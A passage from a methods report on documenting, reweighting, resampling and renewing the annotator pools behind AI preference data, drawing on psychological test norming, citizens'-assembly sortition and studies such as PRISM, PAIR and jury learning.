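Small pools make detailed disclosure risky. Suppose a developer records five yes-or-no traits for 40 annotators, which gives 32 possible combinations. If every combination is equally likely, about 12 of the 40 people will have one nobody else shares. A colleague who knows those five facts about one of those 12 could find that person's row in a published file and see every judgement they made about religion or politics.

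Publishing a separate total for each trait is much safer than publishing full profiles, but small totals can still expose people, sometimes even when they are hidden. If a table lists 40 annotators and the visible age groups add up to 38, readers know that the hidden group has two members. The developer should merge small groups until each has, say, at least five people. Merging protects the annotators but also hides the groups most likely to be missing from the pool, so a developer who needs to report on older people should recruit more of them.

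Anonymity can also prevent a developer from filling in the most important entry. OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT annotators anonymously, so it couldn't have matched their answers to the number of labels each person supplied. A vendor or independent researcher could instead hold the survey answers, match them to the label counts and give the developer only the totals by group. Annotators should be able to decline any question, and the form should show how many did.

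Ethnicity is a particularly sensitive item to report. COTAN expects publishers to describe every norm sample by age, gender, ethnicity and region, because scores on many tests differ along these lines. Timmerman and colleagues advise against separate norms by race or ethnicity, since these traits usually add little once education and social status are known, and using them can stigmatise people. These positions are compatible because a publisher can check whether its sample left people out without doing what the NFL settlement did, which was to compare each person only with their own ethnic group. Developers can also report the ethnic makeup of a pool without training a separate reward model for each group.

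### Commercial secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details about their annotator pools secret. Rivals could estimate a company's spending from the number of comparisons, or use a vendor's name to hire the same specialists. Detailed safety instructions might help people get around a model's restrictions. But the percentage of labels from people over 50 reveals none of this. Pearson, a commercial test publisher, even included the age, ethnicity and education of the MMPI-3 sample in a sales brochure.

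For the rest, Timmerman and colleagues suggest keeping confidential details in separate documentation that test reviewers can see. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already work similarly, since regulators can request more than the public summary contains. The weakness is that the public must trust the reviewers to look. Dutch test users have had some reason to trust them, because the Dutch system had produced almost 30 years of ratings when Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues described it in *The Dutch Review Process for Evaluating the Quality of Psychological Tests* (2010). Annotator pools have no such reviewer, and until they do, a developer should at least publish the full list of items and mark which answers it is withholding, so that readers can tell these from answers nobody recorded.

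### The limits of demographic tables

The best-supported objection to reporting demographic tables is that they explain very little, and the evidence for it includes the study by Orlikowski and colleagues. Two pools with identical tables can produce different labels, especially if the pools are small. A developer could also use a well-balanced table to make a reward model look representative even though a strict entry test had removed everyone with unusual views.

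This is a good argument against a form that contains only demographics, but a weaker one for leaving them out, because a trait that explains little about individual choices can still reverse which response wins when opinion is nearly even. Nobody can tell in advance which traits will matter for a given set of prompts. Under Timmerman and colleagues' rule for test norms, which is useful here, a trait is worth adjusting for only if scores differ by it.

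Developers can apply that rule by reporting how groups labelled as well as who was in them. If 52% of annotators under 35 and 49% of older annotators prefer firm advice to cautious advice, each with a five-point margin of error, the age mix probably matters little for that kind of prompt. If the figures are 65% and 40%, a pool that is three quarters under 35 needs an explanation or a correction. A short table of such results for contested prompts would be more informative than a long list of annotators' characteristics, and would also show when demographics can safely be ignored.

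## How to resample, reweight and renew preference data

A completed reporting form may show that an annotator pool doesn't match its target population. The developer can correct this when recruiting annotators, choosing whose labels to use, deciding how much each label counts, or using the finished model. Later corrections usually cost less, but they rely more on the people already in the pool.

### Quotas at recruitment

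A quota fixes how many annotators a developer takes from each group. Suppose half the target population is women, but only 30% of applicants are. To fill 100 places with 50 women and 50 men, the developer needs about 167 applicants and turns away 67 men.

Most quotas cover one trait at a time, so a pool can meet them all and still be lopsided. A pool of fifty women under 45 and fifty men over 45 satisfies equal quotas for gender and age but has no older women. Quotas for combinations of traits prevent this, but they soon require a very large pool. Four age bands, two genders, three levels of education and five ethnic groups make 120 combinations.

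Quotas on people don't control each group's share of the labels, because some people can label more than others. The developer therefore needs to limit how much each person does, as PRISM did with its limit of six conversations. Some employers, such as OpenAI, can't legally hire by demographic quota, but research platforms such as Prolific let researchers recruit participants by age or gender.

Some developers correct an imbalance after collecting the data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, reports that 69% of the Indian annotators were men, compared with 54% in a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The share of women was 30% overall and 45% in the subset, so even if the subset kept every woman, it would have to leave out a third of the Indian annotators.

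### Drawing a panel from an existing pool

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy question, also have to decide whom to leave out. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, and the minority who volunteer include too many graduates. They then use sortition, or selection by lot, to draw a panel that meets quotas for traits such as age and education.

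Ideally, every volunteer would have the same chance of selection, but quotas make this impossible. If a pool has 80 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2, a panel with equal numbers from each can have at most 40 members. At that size, everyone in group 2 is selected, while people in group 1 have a 25% chance.

When panels had to meet many quotas at once, older selection methods gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance as high as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. It lists some panels that meet the quotas, finds the fairest lottery over them, and keeps adding panels until no other panel would make the lottery fairer. It then uses the lottery to pick a panel.

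Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with a widely used older method on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance of selection was 6.4%. The least likely volunteer had a chance of at most 0.03% under the older method and 2.6% under LEXIMIN. This difference matters to developers because the people with almost no chance tend to have particular combinations of traits, and an annotator panel could meet every quota while routinely excluding them.

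### Weighting the labels

Instead of leaving people out, a developer can keep everyone and count some people's judgements more than others'. The standard survey weight is

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

If the target is 50/50 and the pool is 80/20, people in group 1 get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and people in group 2 get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. When training the reward model, the developer averages the loss for each person, so that busy annotators don't count for more, and multiplies that average by the person's weight. In the A/B/C example, these weights would move B into first place.

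Weighting makes the results less precise, because they depend heavily on a few people. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the 80/20 pool, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000/156.25 = 64. On an evenly divided question, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to 12. The balanced panel of 40 drawn from the same pool has a margin of more than 15 points, so weighting gives a more precise estimate.

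Recruiting a few more people can work even better. Adding seven people from group 2 would raise the effective size from 64 to about 81 and lower that group's weight to just under 2, the maximum COTAN allows for test norms. Adding seven from group 1 instead would raise the effective size by only about one.

Weighting can't help a group with no members in the annotator pool, because there are no labels to weight. A group with one member is almost as hard to correct for. If that person is one of 100 annotators and represents a fifth of the population, they need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size falls to about 22.

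Weighting also cannot correct for annotators who differ from the rest of their group. Suppose 60% of people over 65 dislike a chatty tone, but the over-65s who do online annotation are unusually comfortable with chatbots, and only 30% of them dislike it. Giving those annotators more weight moves the result towards 30%, when it should move towards 60%. Quotas and sortition have the same weakness, since they also choose from the people who came forward.

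Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, test population-aligned instance replication (PAIR), a version of weighting that copies labels instead of assigning them weights. Only the ratio between weights matters, so the developer can multiply 0.625 and 2.5 by 1.6 to get 1 and 4, then include each of group 2's labels four times. This works with any training software, but the number of copies must be whole, so weights of 1 and 1.4 would both round to 1 and leave the imbalance uncorrected.

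The test of PAIR used 3,000 tweets that real people had marked as offensive or not. It simulated a population divided equally between lenient and strict annotators. The chance of calling a tweet offensive was 5 to 30 percentage points below the real rate for lenient annotators and 5 to 30 points above it for strict ones. A representative dataset had six labels of each type per tweet. An unbalanced one had six lenient and three strict labels, and PAIR corrected it by duplicating the strict labels. By Kish's formula, the resulting 12 labels have an effective sample size of only eight, which is less than the nine labels that the simulated annotators supplied.

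The researchers then trained text classifiers and measured the average gap between each predicted probability and the share of real annotators who had called the tweet offensive. With unbalanced data, this gap grew as the two types differed more, but with PAIR it stayed close to the gap for representative data. The accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions was about the same for every dataset. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR did not clearly improve results overall, though it seemed to help on tweets the annotators disagreed on.

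A reward model's predicted probability determines the size of the reward difference between two responses, which matters when the developer trains with a drift penalty. So weighting could be worthwhile even if it rarely changes which response ranks first. But this simulation's conditions favoured PAIR, because the annotator's type was known and explained the entire difference between the groups. Eckman and colleagues note that weights reduce bias only if the traits used to build them are related to the labels, and that real annotators sometimes misreport their traits. Demographics often explain little about individual judgements, so the correction would probably be smaller in practice.

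### A trial of panels and weights

Sana and colleagues tested both sortition and weighting on PRISM, using real people's judgements. Their target population was American adults, and their pool was the 1,394 PRISM participants with usable comparisons. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota allowed a deviation of a tenth of the target, so a category containing 20% of adults had to make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. They set no limits for people who answered "other" or declined to answer. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 people, about a tenth of the pool.

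LEXIMIN gave each participant i a chance πᵢ of selection. The researchers then trained language models with two objectives. The hard panel used only the comparisons of one randomly drawn panel, while the soft panel used everyone's, weighted by their chance of selection. If Lᵢ is person i's average loss and k is the panel size, then

hard-panel loss = (1/k) × sum of Lᵢ over the panel

soft-panel loss = (1/k) × sum of πᵢLᵢ over the whole pool

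The hard-panel loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, equals the soft-panel loss, because person i appears on a fraction πᵢ of those panels. In the 80/20 example, the selection chances of 25% and 100% have the same one-to-four ratio as the survey weights. With several quotas, the lottery and survey weighting can give different weights.

The researchers compared these models with one trained on the whole pool, one trained on PRISM's own US sample, and one without preference training. They evaluated all five models with a 75-clause version of the constitution that about 1,000 American adults helped write for Huang and colleagues. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. Each model answered every question, and GPT-5.2 ranked the answers from best to worst five times per question, with the answers in random order.

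The table below covers the largest language model tested, a Llama with 8 billion parameters. A model's points are the average number of the other four models it beat. The number of passes is how many times training used each comparison on average, calculated from the size of each dataset.

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Passes | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | About 20 | 2.46 |
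| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | About 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Whole pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.49 |

The hard panel beat the whole pool in 61.8% of comparisons and the US sample in 57.6%. The soft panel beat the whole pool in 52.0%. The order was the same for two smaller Llama models, but the soft panel's lead over the whole pool was smaller.

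Sana and colleagues conclude that enforcing representativeness brings a model closer to the public's values, but their results support this only weakly. The two objectives are equal on average, so if representativeness explained the hard panel's large lead, the soft panel should have had a similar one. The difference between their leads probably has another cause.

Luck in the draw is one possible explanation. The researchers trained on a single panel, and their confidence intervals don't include the variation between panels. They suggest that LEXIMIN's protection of rare combinations of traits may have helped, but that protection applies to the lottery as a whole, and any one panel still leaves out about 1,250 people.

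Repetition might also explain the ranking. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so those with less data saw each comparison more often, and the models' ranking follows the number of passes over the data. The order stayed the same when the researchers shortened training for the two small datasets, but the hard panel's model still saw each comparison about 12 times. A useful control would be a model given the same amount of training on data from 145 people drawn at random from the whole pool.

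The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of its 145 members came from the study's US participants, and 27 came from the UK. A British Catholic could fill a place meant to represent American Catholics. Yet this panel beat PRISM's US sample on a constitution written by Americans, so resemblance to Americans was probably not the main reason for its success.

The soft panel's gain is easier to interpret because it used the same comparisons as the whole pool. But it gave each person an equal base weight before adjusting for demographics, while training on the whole pool gave more weight to people with more comparisons. Part of the two-point gain could therefore come from the equal weighting rather than the demographic adjustment. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so people might not notice any difference. The researchers trained with DPO, so the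 effect on a separate reward model is untested.

### Choosing a jury when the model is used

All these methods set the mix of annotators before training. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose it afterwards. Its model predicts how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new text, using the text and the annotator's groups and past ratings. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system randomly picks annotators who fit. It averages the jurors' predicted ratings, repeats this with 100 different juries and reports the median result.

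They tested the method on 107,620 online comments that about 17,000 annotators had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average. Using annotators' groups cut the error to 0.81, and adding their individual identities cut it to 0.61, so most of the improvement came from the individual identities. For Black annotators, whose ratings the standard classifier predicted worst, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

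The researchers also asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original pool, and changed about 14% of toxicity decisions. The changes were concentrated among comments that the annotators had disagreed about. But the 14% comes from comparing the new juries with a standard classifier, so it combines the effects of a new jury and a more accurate model. Running the jury model with the original mix of annotators would separate the two effects.

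A jury lets a developer use different people for different questions without collecting new labels. For example, a medical question could go to a jury with more patients. A jury can't include people who aren't in the dataset, and Gordon and colleagues' system doesn't allow groups with too few members to fill repeated juries.

Jury learning also depends on having enough labels from each person. In Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, it was often among the better methods on four smaller datasets but did much worse on the toxicity ratings. This may be because only 40% of annotators overlapped between training and testing on that dataset, compared with at least 85% on the others. Xu and colleagues also tried filling gaps with labels from a language model told to answer as a person with certain traits.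 These agreed moderately well with people's labels, but a group missing from the data has no human labels to check them against.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) extends the idea to reward models. Each juror's reward is a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, so the developer estimates only a few weights per person. The jurors then rank several responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer chooses this rule openly, whereas ordinary reward-model training applies something close to Borda count by default.

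So far Freedman has tested this only on simulated people, with invented moral outlooks for the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. After 20 comparisons per person, the fitted rewards ordered 86 to 91% of response pairs correctly. Four voting rules agreed on the winner in seven of nine cases when all jurors came from the same century, but in only one of three when the jury mixed centuries. The choice of rule may therefore matter most for the diverse juries that developers would want.

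### How test publishers link old and new norms

None of these corrections keeps preference data current. Test publishers have long tracked what changes between two editions by giving both norming groups some of the same items.

They can ask the same people to take both editions, as in the studies Flynn collected, or include some of the same questions in both. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 60 out of 100 on an old test, and this year's pupils averaged 60 on a new one. The two groups may be equally good, or this year's pupils may be better and have taken a harder test. If the tests share 20 questions, and last year's pupils averaged 12 on them while this year's averaged 14, this year's pupils are probably better.

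The publisher can then convert the scores. If the SD is 4 on the shared questions and 20 on the whole test, this year's pupils are half an SD ahead. They would have averaged about 70 on the old test, so a 60 on the new test corresponds to about a 70 on the old one. This works only if the shared questions measure the same thing in both years. They won't if teachers have drilled pupils on them.

### An anchor set for preference data

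An anchor set, the old comparisons that former and new annotators both judge, can do a similar job for preference data if the new annotators also judge pairs of responses from current language models. Suppose the developer tracks how often people choose the longer response:

| Who judged | Which comparisons | Chose the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Former annotators, originally | Anchor set | 60% |
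| The same annotators, now | Anchor set | 55% |
| New annotators | Anchor set | 48% |
| New annotators | Pairs of new responses | 40% |

The first and last rows alone show a drop of 20 points but not its causes. With the middle rows, a developer can attribute five points to people changing their minds, seven to the change of annotators and eight to the new responses. The first row should include only the former annotators who return, since they may differ from those who don't.

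The developer can't use these figures to convert old labels into new ones, the way a test publisher converts scores. A harder test changes what a score of 60 is worth, but when people start to prefer the shorter response, the ranking itself changes. The anchor set shows where the difference comes from, and the developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow.

A small anchor set will miss most changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 55%, the developer needs about 1,500 independent judgements from each pool. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes fewer than 400. These numbers would be somewhat higher if each person judged many pairs, because one person's labels resemble one another. But having the same people judge the same pairs again makes a change in their views easier to detect.

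The anchor set should contain mostly contested comparisons, where small changes can reverse the result, and a few obvious ones to catch carelessness. Freedman similarly has new participants answer some of the original questions, choosing topics on which values seem likely to change, such as marriage. A set chosen only in this way could exaggerate the overall change and miss unexpected changes, so some comparisons should be chosen at random. The developer should also keep the set out of the training data, for the same reason that schools shouldn't teach the questions on a test.

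Ghafouri and colleagues describe checks that fit easily into an anchor set. The developer can repeat items, reword them to see whether people are responding to the phrasing, and randomise the order of responses to see whether people favour the first one. To find out whether groups understand a word such as "helpful" differently, researchers need several items about the same quality and a record of who answered them.

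### When to renew

After collecting new labels, a developer has to decide how many old ones to keep. Recent labels are more current, but using only those means relying on fewer people. Freedman proposes keeping the annotators from the latest ω rounds of collection and proves a limit on the resulting error. If the population's values change by at most δ per round, the part of the error due to old data is at most

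(ω − 1)δ / 2

Suppose opinion on a question shifts by two percentage points a year, and the developer recruits 100 new annotators annually. Using one year of data adds no error from age, but the margin of error is about ten points. Using three years adds two points of error from age and reduces the margin to about six. Using ten years adds nine points of error from age and reduces the margin to about three. Of these options, three years gives the smallest total.

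Freedman's proof measures only changes that the shared reward functions can express. If people begin to dislike something that none of those functions captures, such as heavy formatting, new jurors' weights can't represent the change. The developer then has to train new reward functions.

The table below lists proposed triggers for a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, with 1,000 from each of 100 annotators. The costs assume $2 per judgement, including fees. The thresholds are starting points for developers to adjust once they have their own results.

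| Trigger | What the developer does | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group needs a weight above 2 | Recruits more people from that group | $14,000 for seven people | Limit inferred from test norms; weighting tested with DPO, not on a separate reward model |
| A year has passed, or the instructions have changed | Has former and new annotators judge the anchor set | $6,000 for 3,000 judgements | Inferred from testing |
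| Former annotators' choices shift by five points or more | Relabels contested prompts and drops the oldest labels | $40,000 for 20,000 judgements | Inferred from testing; Freedman's version tested on simulated people |
| Only the new annotators differ | Reweights the labels or changes recruitment | Little, unless recruitment is necessary | Inferred from testing |
| Accuracy on clear pairs of new responses falls by three points | Collects comparisons of the current model's responses | $20,000 for 10,000 judgements | New comparisons tested on reward models by Anthropic in 2022; threshold inferred |
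| The reward model has a new base model | Retrains on the existing labels and checks the anchor set | Computing, but no new labels | Effect of the base model tested on reward models; check inferred |

A yearly check costs about 3% of the $200,000 needed to replace the whole dataset. Checks are much more frequent than COTAN's 15-year limit for test norms would require, because chatbots and the annotator workforce change faster than IQ scores do. The five-point threshold is about the smallest change that can be reliably detected with 1,500 judgements per pool, and a shift of that size changed the winner in the A/B/C example.

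The accuracy trigger should be a drop from the reward model's own starting accuracy, because even a newly trained model poorly predicts the choices of people outside its training data. In *PEBS*, a reward model trained on 1,113 PRISM participants correctly predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. A fixed requirement of 70% would have triggered new data collection as soon as the model was trained.

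Renewing the preference data also makes it harder to compare versions of a model over time. The developer can't publish conversion tables like the ones the College Board published for the SAT, but it can run the old and new reward models on the same responses and report how often they give different responses the top score. People should read a sample of those cases before the new reward model replaces the old one, in case the new annotators mainly prefer flattery.
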